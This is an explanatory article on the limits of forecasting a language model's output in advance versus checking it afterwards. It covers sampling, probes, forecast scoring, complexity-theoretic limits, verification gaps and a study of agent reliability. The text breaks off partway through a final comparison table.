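# Predicting a language model's output in advance and evaluating it afterwards: the limits of each

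## Predicting an output and judging one: the basic terms

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. People use these models to answer questions, draft documents and write software, and they want to know whether the results will be good enough. They can make an advance prediction, which is a forecast about an output before the model has produced any of it, or an after-the-fact evaluation, which is a judgement of an output that already exists.

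Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that sorts a list of numbers. She has a dozen tests: scrambled lists, an empty list, and a list with repeated numbers, each with its correct result. She can estimate beforehand how likely the function is to pass, or she can wait for the code and run the tests, which takes about a second. She can run the tests without knowing how the model works, but to make the estimate she needs at least some record of how the model has done on similar requests.

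### How a model produces text

The prompt is the text the user supplies. The model handles it as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities for the next token, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. The program appends that token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. According to *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025), the loop stops when the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length.

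A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If token *i* has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one step with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At temperature 1 the probabilities come to 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099, so about one run in three continues with something other than "cat". At temperature 0.5 the formula gives 0.864, 0.117 and 0.019, and at temperature 2 it gives 0.502, 0.304 and 0.194. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46 for "cat" at those two settings, which do not follow from its own scores.)

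A user can remove the random draw by always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, warns that this produces repetitive text. The technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports the same problem in long outputs, so its evaluations sample at a temperature of 0.6. In ordinary use, then, the same prompt can produce different text on every run.

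Many current models write a reasoning trace, a stretch of working, before the answer. When training an early version of R1, DeepSeek used a template to instruct the model to put its reasoning in one marked block and its answer in another. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens during training. The model samples these tokens like any others, and the answer depends on them. If the sampled trace for the sorting request ends with a plan to split the list in half repeatedly, the code will probably do that too. The trace is part of the output even when a provider hides it from the user.

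### What there is to predict

The most ambitious prediction is of the exact text. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If each of 100 tokens had a probability of 0.95, the whole text would have a probability of about 0.6%. Predicting an output word for word is therefore feasible only when the output is very short or tightly constrained. Under greedy decoding, running the model would reveal the text, but that produces the output instead of predicting it in advance.

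Properties of the text, such as its length, its format or whether the model refuses the request, are easier to predict than the exact wording. Many possible texts share the same property, and their probabilities add up. The programmer can be nearly sure that a request for Python code will produce Python code, even though she cannot guess the variable names.

She mostly cares whether the output will be acceptable. Here too, many different texts can meet the same standard. A one-line call to the language's built-in sorting routine passes her tests, and so does a correct forty-line routine written from scratch. She can therefore be nearly certain that the output will be acceptable without being able to predict its text. Predicting acceptability differs from predicting length or format because the forecaster has to anticipate a verdict as well as an output, and the forecast has no definite meaning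 until somebody sets the standard.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) separates several standards of success: the answer from one greedy run is correct, the most frequent answer among several runs is correct, or at least one of several runs is correct. If a model solves a problem in 30% of runs, a single run will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is 83%. The outcome can also depend on the token budget. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) counts responses that run out of tokens as a third outcome, beside correct and incorrect ones, and tracks how the share of each changes as the budget grows.

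### When something can be known

Before the model has processed the prompt, a forecaster can use the prompt and the model's record on earlier prompts. An assessor is a separate predictor, trained on that record, that estimates the model's chance of success on a new prompt without seeing the output. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assessors, includes baseline assessors that use only the wording of the prompt. A forecast at this point can save all the computation that a failed run would have used.

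Once the model has processed the prompt, a predictor can also use its activations, the internal values computed during processing. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from several older models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, taken before the first token of the response was generated. The probes predicted the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps, the animal that would appear in a story and the correctness of an answer, all better than chance. Unlike the prompt's wording, activations contain information about how this particular model has processed the prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that, for one small mathematics model under greedy decoding, a probe ranked a random success above a random failure 84% of the time, compared with 64% for a predictor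 based on word frequencies.

That advantage is less reliable when the model has yet to generate a long trace. In the same experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, the figure for a simple linear probe fell from 78% to 64% as the reasoning effort rose from low to high. A more flexible probe still reached 76% at high effort, so at least part of the signal was still present in a different form.

During generation, the new information is the tokens drawn so far. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) isolates their contribution by predicting a model's decisions from its stated probabilities, and its stated probabilities from its decisions. The evidence was taken either after the same partial reasoning as the response being predicted or after different partial reasoning on the same case. Evidence from a different trace had some predictive value, but evidence from the same trace generally did better,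 sometimes by a wide margin. This means the partial text determines some things that the model and the prompt leave open.

Useful forecasts are possible very early in a response. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly. Among responses that had not yet stated an answer, a probe 48 tokens into the reasoning ranked eventual successes above failures about 76% of the time. Only 45 of those 412 responses were wrong, so the estimate is rough, and some of the signal may come from the question rather than the 48 tokens. A given probe does not always become more accurate as the response gets longer. Dong and colleagues found that accuracy started high, fell in the middle of a response and recovered towards the end. They interpret the dip as a phase of local, token-by-token writing, but it may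 also occur because probes trained beforehand work poorly on activations from the middle of a text.

Hidden reasoning makes it hard to distinguish a forecast from an evaluation. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models estimated their chance of solving a coding task before attempting it. The researchers switched hidden reasoning off or used models without it, because a reasoning model could solve the entire task in its reasoning trace before stating its "forecast".

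Once the output is complete, no sampling remains, and the question is whether this particular text meets the standard. Evaluators can also use evidence that wasn't available before, such as the results of running the code. A programmer checking a sorting function no longer needs to know how often the model gets sorting wrong, because she can run the function on an empty list and check the result.

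A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a finished output. DeepSeek's work on R1 involved several kinds. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with a known one; for programming problems, the code ran against test cases. No such rule exists for helpfulness and safety, so the team trained reward models, which score responses, on 66,000 pairs of compared responses and 106,000 responses with safety labels. Human verdicts came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. A language model can also serve as a verifier, called a judge model, and a proof checker can confirm each step of a mathematical argument written in a formal language. These verifiers differ a good deal in how often they are right. A test suite, for example, can miss a fault that its tests don't cover.

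### One instance and an average

An instance is one prompt or task item. A benchmark is a collection of instances, and its headline figure is an average over them. For example, Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 questions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. They sampled 64 runs per question to get this figure.

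Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) use the 79.8% figure in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* to explain why they built ADeLe, a set of benchmark questions annotated with the demands that each makes on a model. They argue that nobody can make an informed estimate for an individual question from that figure. In their 2025 preprint of the same title, they add that this holds even for someone who knows that one question is very easy and another very difficult.

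A model can average about 80% by solving every question in four runs out of five, or by always solving four-fifths of the questions and never solving the rest. In the first case, every question has the same chance of being solved, so no forecaster can tell the questions apart, and a second attempt is worthwhile on any of them. In the second case, a good forecaster could be right every time, and further attempts on the unsolved questions would be wasted.

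A model's average score on a set of questions is a sound forecast for a question drawn at random from that set, but not for questions from other sets. The makers of GSM8K (school word problems) and OlymMATH (olympiad problems) present their benchmarks as tests of mathematical reasoning, yet Zhou and colleagues list a smaller relative of R1 at 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH.

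The quantity to estimate for a single instance is its success rate, the share of repeated runs that give an acceptable output. Estimating it takes many runs. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 50 runs per question for their smaller models but only five for GPT-OSS-20B, to limit the expense. If the true rate is one half, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 runs and 22 with five.

### How to score a forecast

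One outcome cannot refute a probability, since a function with a 90% chance of passing will sometimes fail. Scoring takes a series of forecasts. Suppose the programmer makes five requests and writes down a probability of success before each (the numbers are invented):

| Request | Forecast | Tests | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list of numbers | 0.9 | passed | 0.01 | 0.11 |
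| Sort names, ignoring capitals | 0.8 | passed | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Sort dates in mixed formats | 0.7 | failed | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Sort without the built-in routine | 0.4 | passed | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Sort a file too large for memory | 0.2 | failed | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.6 | 3 of 5 | 0.188 | 0.534 |

The column of test results comes from after-the-fact evaluation, so every score for a forecaster depends on a verifier.

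Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Her forecasts average 0.6 and three of the five functions passed, so her forecasts are calibrated overall. A proper check would need many forecasts at each probability level, to see, for example, whether about 80% of the requests she marked 0.8 succeed.

Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Three successes and two failures make six pairs. She gave the success the higher forecast in five of them, all except the pair where the success got 0.4 and the failure 0.7, so her AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

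The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and hers is 0.188. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Log loss penalizes misplaced confidence much more heavily. A forecast of 0.99 for a function that fails adds 0.98 to the Brier sum but 4.6 to the log-loss sum, and a forecast of 1 for a function that fails makes the log loss infinite.

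Suppose she had written 0.6 every time. Her forecasts would be perfectly calibrated on these five requests, but their AUROC would be 0.5, because every pair is a tie and a tie counts as half. The Brier score would rise to 0.24 and the log loss to 0.673. If she wants to use two of the functions without testing them, her original forecasts would lead her to choose the ones marked 0.9 and 0.8, which both passed. With 0.6 for every request, she has to pick at random, with a 30% chance that both work. Someone who forecasts 79.8% for every AIME question likewise can't tell which answers are more likely to be correct.

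A forecaster can get a low Brier score without distinguishing good outputs from bad ones. If 95% of outputs are acceptable, always forecasting 0.95 gives a score below 0.05. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also report a rescaled version, based on the work of the statistician Robert Winkler, in which a forecaster who always states the average rate scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

Forecasts can also rank outcomes well but give the wrong probabilities. If the programmer halved all five of her forecasts, their order would not change and the AUROC would stay at 0.83, but the Brier score would worsen to 0.287, which is worse than even the constant forecast's score. She could still use the halved numbers to decide which functions to test first, but not to decide whether a request is worth running, because that depends on the probability itself.

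## What theory says about predicting and checking

A second copy of any language model can perfectly predict the original's output. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) describes a model as a computable function of the prompt and a seed, the number that determines all the random draws. Someone with the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the prompt and the seed can run the copy and get the exact output in advance, provided the hardware does the arithmetic in the same way. Without the seed, the most anyone can know is the probability of each output.

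This forecast saves nothing, because the copy does as much computation as the original. The important question is whether another predictor could use less computation in total, or fewer steps that have to happen one after another. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has produced its clearest results about sequential steps.

### Why some answers have no shallow shortcut

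Complexity theorists often model a computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine some inputs into an output. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. Gates on separate paths can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation would take with unlimited processors.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates an upper bound on opaque serial depth for one forward pass, the trip through a model's layers that produces one token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the maximum length of about 131,000 tokens, it is 11,662. Doubling the text adds only 20 steps to the bound, because the number of layers stays the same and the model handles the extra tokens in parallel.

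The theorems idealize this slightly by assuming that a gate can read any number of inputs at once, which removes the logarithm and leaves a constant depth. TC⁰ is the class of functions computed by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates can also take a majority vote. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can compute only functions in TC⁰ if it has to answer in one pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the transformer also stores each number in a fixed number of bits, it can compute only functions in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates.

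A written reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought) lifts the limit. The model reads each token it has written on the next pass, so every token can build on the one before, and a trace of T tokens amounts to T passes in sequence. Li and colleagues showed that T tokens are enough to compute anything that a circuit of T gates can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a slightly idealized transformer grows with the length of its trace, relative to an input of length n:

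- With about log n tokens, it gains little.
- With a number of tokens proportional to n, it can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a small fixed memory.
- With a polynomial number, such as n² or n³, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Suppose a predictor of fixed depth and polynomial size reproduced every answer of every such reasoning model. Some of those models solve the hardest problems in P, so the predictor would solve them too, and every problem in P would be in TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe that P is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, the predictor cannot exist. The argument depends on the size limit because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, a lookup table with the right output for every possible input would be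 shallow, but its size would grow exponentially.

Those results concern transformers that someone could build in principle. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that applies to any transformer, however its developers trained it. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. If a shallow program tries to imitate the model's reasoning traces, the average distance between the distributions of its traces and the model's (0 if they are identical, 1 if they have no trace in common) must be at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. If the distance were any smaller, the model could produce the answer from the imitated trace in one more pass, and the program and that pass together would be a shallow computation that beats the ceiling.

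Their main test case uses the group A₅, a set of 60 ways to rearrange five objects. The input is a list of rearrangements, and the answer is the single rearrangement equivalent to doing them all in order. For long lists, no shallow circuit should do better than guessing, which is right one time in 60, though this also depends on an unproven assumption about complexity classes. He and colleagues trained small transformers to write down the running result after each item, and these models solved lists of every length tested, up to 128. When they replaced this trace with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained to answer without a trace could follow about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. A predictor of limited depth can therefore do well on short problems but fail completely on longer ones of the same kind.

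### What the argument leaves open

A predictor can take many sequential steps and still use little compute. A ten-line program that combines the rearrangements one by one takes as many sequential steps as the small transformer, but each step is a table lookup instead of a pass through a neural network. The program predicts the answer of any model that solves the task, using a tiny fraction of the model's compute. The theorems also allow for a small language model that writes its own trace and usually reaches the same answer as a large one.

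Typical prompts may be easier than the worst ones. Merrill and Sabharwal's limits, like those of Li and colleagues, apply to circuits that must be right on every input. According to He and colleagues, a shallow circuit that can't do this may still be right on all but a vanishing fraction of inputs. The A₅ problem is hard on average, but nobody knows how accurate a shallow circuit could be on ordinary mathematics questions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, replacing the trace with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%.

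Those figures measure how much the four models depend on their traces, but a different shallow predictor might do better. In the team's own tests on another group, small models trained without a trace got only a quarter of the long lists right, even though a perfect shallow solution exists for that group, because training had not found it.

The argument is also about computing the answer, but a user may only want to know whether the answer will be right. On long A₅ lists, a shallow predictor can only guess the trained transformer's answer, but anyone who has seen the transformer's record can predict that the answer will be correct. He and colleagues also gave the problem in words to Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open model. It was right on 62% of lists with four rotations, 29% of lists with eight and at most 7.5% of longer ones. Someone can therefore usefully predict whether Qwen3-32B will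 be right by counting the rotations, without working out the answer.

However, such properties are not always easier to predict than the output. For example, if a question has a yes-or-no answer, a forecaster who knows the right answer and can predict whether the model will get it wrong can also predict the model's answer.

### Claims that prediction is impossible in principle

Some writers make a stronger argument based on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this to any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

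*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the proof, which turns a test for the property into a test for halting. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever returns an unsorted list. For any program X and input w, we can write a new program that runs X on w, ignores the result and then returns an unsorted list. The new program returns that list exactly when X halts on w. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

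*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to AI and concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every possible model, whether all its outputs meet a given standard. The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs, so it may still be possible to decide the question for a particular one, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out.

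Unlike arbitrary programs, language models in use always stop, because the surrounding software limits the length of the output, as Melo and colleagues note. Whether the output on one prompt has a testable property can therefore be determined by running the model and applying the test. Establishing the property for all prompts would require running all of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, so this is possible in principle but would take far too much computation. The results on sequential steps are a better guide to the computation required than Rice's theorem is.

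An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its outputs. If its outer loop has no limit, the original problem can return. Capping the total number of steps prevents this.

Limiting output length has a similar effect on evaluating outputs. Amer and colleagues study guards, programs that block or pass a finished output. If a model can produce every finite string, a guard that never errs exists only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the rule. If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a perfect guard could look up each verdict in a complete list.

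The list can exist even if nobody knows how to write it. For example, a few lines of code can search for an odd perfect number (an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) and delete a file on finding one. Whether the program will ever delete the file has a definite answer, but mathematicians don't know it. However, even the theorem for unlimited outputs sets no minimum on the average error. A guard can be wrong about infinitely many strings and still be accurate in ordinary use if those strings hardly ever occur.

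In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) also appeals to computational irreducibility, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to find out what some complex programs will do is to run them. This limit applies to predicting a program's behaviour in full detail. But Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that irreducible systems can be predictable at a large scale if the observer ignores small details.

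*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. But even if some questions about a system are undecidable, most of its behaviour can still be easy to predict, such as whether it will reply in the language of the prompt.

Yampolskiy's proof concerns superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. He concludes that nobody can precisely and consistently predict such a system's specific actions.

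The argument is plausible for an unaided person who tries to work out every action the system will take. It fails for someone who runs a copy of the system, or who takes a year to work out what the system decided in a second, because neither person has to be as smart as the system. It also does not rule out forecasts that are right nine times out of ten, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance. The argument does not apply to a model that is weaker than the forecaster at the task, though such a model's mistakes may be hard to foresee for other reasons.

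### Predicting the outcome without the moves

In a 2008 essay that Yampolskiy quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that an intelligent system's actions can be unpredictable while their outcome is predictable. The article *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play equally well by making them. Its programmers couldn't predict them all, but they knew it would steer the game towards a win. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, adds that as a chess program gets stronger, we become surer of the result and less sure of its next move.

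*Vingean uncertainty* then describes a spectator who gives a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves. If there are 20 moves and she has no idea which is best, she can give each of them 5%. A player called RandomBlue then replaces Deep Blue and picks its moves at random according to her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason she missed, whereas one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

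So she forecasts the result from what she knows about how the player chooses its moves, and she could not have worked it out from the move probabilities alone. For a language model, that knowledge is mostly the model's record on similar tasks, and the outcome is predictable only if the record is consistently good or consistently bad. Qwen3-32B gets 62% of the four-rotation lists right, so the outcome of a single attempt is quite uncertain. By contrast, in games as simple as noughts and crosses, people already know the best moves and can predict both the play and the result.

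### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

For some problems, checking a finished output is far easier than producing it. For example, splitting 8,051 into two smaller factors by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, the last by 83. Someone who already has the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication.

Some numbers are easier to factor than others. For example, anyone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can get both factors at once. But nobody has published a fast method for ordinary computers that factors every number of several hundred digits, and nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. Multiplying two numbers of that size, by contrast, takes a small fraction of a second.

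Hamiltonian cycles are another standard example. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines, and a Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip along the lines that visits every point exactly once. You can check a proposed route through 20 points by confirming that it visits each point once and that its 20 lines exist. Finding a route may require a search among about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible orderings. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but every known method can take exponentially long on the worst graphs.

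Problems like this one, where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, belong to the class NP. If P equalled NP, which few researchers expect, a computer could also find solutions in polynomial time, and checking would lose much of its advantage over solving.

The computation needed to check an output also depends on how much of the work it contains. He and colleagues explain that a verifier can check a reasoning trace in a single pass if every step follows easily from the input and a few earlier steps. In the A₅ problem, it can check all the steps at once by combining each running result with the next rearrangement and comparing this with the next running result. If the model gives only its final answer, no reliable shallow checker should exist, because somebody could use one to test all 60 possible answers in parallel and so solve the problem by shallow means.

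### A model that recognises cycles it cannot find

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, examined whether a model has to learn to produce solutions in order to recognise them. They compared two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model is a language model with an added component that outputs a score. An implicit reward model has no such component, and its score for a response y to a prompt x comes from the language model's own probabilities:

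r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π is the probability under the trained model, π_ref is the probability under the model before this training, and β is a constant. Raising the score of a correct response also makes the model more likely to write it. One might therefore expect an implicit reward model to become a good verifier only by also becoming a good generator.

Razin and colleagues proved that this is not necessary. They count a reward model as a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct response at least δ higher than every incorrect one. They construct a model that meets this condition even though its total probability of producing a correct response rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that used to produce a correct response once in a trillion attempts would then do so at most about 2.7 times in a trillion,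 and it would still rank every correct response above every incorrect one. This is possible because the score measures how much a response's probability has changed, so a correct response can score higher than an incorrect one and still be very unlikely.

They then trained Pythia-1B, a small model from 2023, on graphs that each had at least one Hamiltonian cycle. Each training example paired an ordering of the points that formed a cycle with one that didn't. On unseen graphs, the implicit reward model picked the correct ordering 99.3% of the time, and the explicit one 98.0%. When they had the implicit model generate cycles, it produced no correct ones, even for graphs from its training set.

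This is a clear case of a generation-verification gap, a difference between how well a model recognises good outputs and how well it produces them. The size of the gap in everyday work is a separate, empirical question. Choosing the better of two orderings is easier than judging one alone, and the team trained the model only on comparisons. Its failure to generate cycles is therefore weak evidence of what a larger model, or one trained for the purpose, could do.

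### Where checking gets no easier

One answer to a question can take seconds to verify when the opposite answer is practically impossible to verify. Suppose a model's answer is that a graph has no Hamiltonian cycle, which is a round trip that visits every point exactly once. If a cycle existed, the route itself would be the evidence. Nobody knows a form of short evidence that works for all graphs without one, and most complexity theorists suspect that none exists. A checker can confirm some cases at a glance, because a point with only one line can't be part of a round trip. In other cases the checker may have to repeat the whole search.

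The absence of bugs is similarly hard to prove. One failing test proves that a sorting function has a bug, but a dozen passing tests don't prove that it has none, because there are infinitely many possible lists. Amer and colleagues give an exact version of this for programs that perform some harmful action. An algorithm can eventually list all the harmful programs by running every program on every input for longer and longer, but no algorithm can do the same for the safe ones.

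One can get around this by restricting the programs or by asking for different evidence. If a checker can compute from every program's text a limit on how many steps it will take, the checker can run the program for that long on a given input and see what it does. A customer can also require code to come with a proof of correctness, which a proof checker can confirm, though finding the proof is then the hard part.

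Amer and colleagues describe another option, checking the program while it runs. A monitor can stop a program just before it takes an action on a forbidden list, even though no algorithm can always tell from the program's text whether it would reach that action. The monitor must be able to see and block every action. It is of little use if the program only writes an ordinary file and the harm comes from what somebody later does with the contents.

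Long-run effects are hard to check for a different reason. If a model drafts a business strategy, a reader can check the sums and sources today, but evidence on whether the strategy works will take years to arrive. Until then, judging the strategy also means making a forecast, about the world instead of the model. Even after ten years, it may be hard to separate the strategy's effects from everything else that happened.

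Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can pick out the messages that lead a certain idealized recipient to a harmful act. That recipient carries out any program in a message exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They state that their result is not a theorem about persuasion, so it doesn't settle what anyone can know about how a text affects real people.

### Four combinations

A task can be predictable without being checkable, and vice versa. In the table below, a task is predictable if someone can say beforehand, with good reason, whether the output will be acceptable. It is checkable if the user can reliably tell afterwards, with little effort, whether it was. Both depend on the people involved as well as the task. A user who can't read Portuguese can't check a Portuguese translation, but a bilingual colleague can.

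A task could be predictable but not checkable. A forecaster learns from past verdicts, and these can come from experts who examined a sample of earlier outputs, even if the user could not afford that for every output.

| Predictable? | Checkable? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A function that sorts a list of numbers and has to pass a dozen stated tests |
| No | Yes | A Hamiltonian cycle in a large graph, from a model that finds one in some graphs and not in others |
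| Yes | No | A routine letter in a language the user can't read, from a model whose earlier translations bilingual reviewers have approved |
| No | No | A business strategy whose results will take ten years to appear |

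## How predictability varies with the task

A forecaster who knows exactly how often a model succeeds at a task can't tell how a single run will end unless the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. If the model succeeds in 70% of runs, the best forecast is a probability of 0.7. Its squared error is 0.09 when a run succeeds and 0.49 when it fails, which averages 0.21 across runs. The average is 0.0475 at a success rate of 95% and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 50%.

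### Noise and ignorance

For a true success rate p and a forecast f, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The p(1 − p) term is noise, which remains however much the forecaster learns about the model and the task. The (f − p)² term is ignorance, which disappears if she finds out the true rate. Someone who forecasts 0.5 for the 70% task has an expected score of 0.25, of which 0.21 is noise and 0.04 is ignorance.

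How much of the uncertainty is noise depends on what the predictor can observe. None of it is noise to someone who has the seed and a copy of the model, but all the random draws are noise to a user who has only the prompt and the model's record.

A benchmark average doesn't show how much of a forecast's error comes from randomness in the model's output and how much from the forecaster's ignorance. One model might solve each question in four runs out of five, while another always solves the same four-fifths of the questions. Forecasting a 0.8 probability of success on every question gives an expected Brier score of 0.16 for both. The first model's score is due entirely to randomness between runs, and the second's to the forecaster not knowing which questions it solves.

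Repeated runs can help distinguish noise from consistent differences between tasks, because noise produces different results on the same task. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites an early result from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, that agents that succeed in 60% of single runs may be consistent across repeated runs only 25% of the time. If these agents always solved some tasks and never solved the others, they would solve 60% of the tasks every time. If they had a 60% chance on every task, they would solve only 8% five times in a row. The result is between these two cases, so the agents seem to solve some tasks dependably and get varying results on others.

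### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the most thorough measurement of this kind. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model worked as an agent with tools on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and each has a single correct answer. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent issues refunds and changes bookings for a simulated customer. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

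Every agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, but reasoning models don't let users choose the temperature, so those ran at their default settings. For each task t, the team computed p̂_t, the share of the five runs that succeeded, and averaged over the T tasks:

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ_t (2p̂_t − 1)².

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and one fails, and 0.04 if three succeed and two fail. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's announcement of the preprint, gave a range of 30% to 75%, but it used a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which uses the corrected formula and includes some newer models, gives a range of 0.55 to 0.87 for scores averaged over both benchmarks.

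We can estimate noise from these scores. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the average noise in the observed runs is (1 − consistency)/4. Five runs understate the true noise by a fifth on average, so the estimate for a new run should be 5/4 of that. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives an accuracy of 62.8% and an outcome consistency of 0.60. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 79.5% and 0.83. The estimated noise is therefore about 0.125 on GAIA and 0.053 on τ-bench, which means that two runs of the same task ended differently about a quarter of the time on GAIA and about one time in nine on τ-bench.

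A poor agent can be highly consistent. The weakest agent on GAIA answered 12.9% of questions correctly, but its outcome consistency of 0.84 tied for the highest because it repeatedly failed the same questions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs vary more. Part of the reason may also be that weaker models fail more consistently.

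The agents' methods varied too. They tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run, but in different orders. The number of tokens and tool calls also varied, especially on GAIA, so a user would have trouble forecasting a task's cost as well as its result.

### What the agents knew after finishing

Rabanser and colleagues also measured what they call predictability, but they did so by asking agents to evaluate their own work afterwards. Once an agent had finished a task, they showed it the full history of the run and asked for its confidence, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded.

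Recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, are noticeably better at estimating how often they succeed overall (calibration). Their ability to tell which of their attempts failed (discrimination) improved on τ-bench but showed no clear gain on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The 15 agents' AUROC scores for discrimination on GAIA range from 0.57 to 0.80. The team suggests that discrimination is easier on τ-bench because the simulated customer's replies give the agent some feedback.

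Errors in a benchmark can also make an agent look overconfident, because a correct solution the agent was confident in is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. When the team put the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks back in, calibration got worse for nearly every agent.

The table below compares GPT-5.5's own confidence with advance forecasts from two forecasters. The first knows only the average success rate and states it for every task, while the second knows each task's true success rate. The table's figures are calculated from the published accuracy and consistency, and the middle row follows from the published Brier results. Lower figures are better.

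| Forecast | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| The average success rate, for every task | 0.234 | 0.163 |
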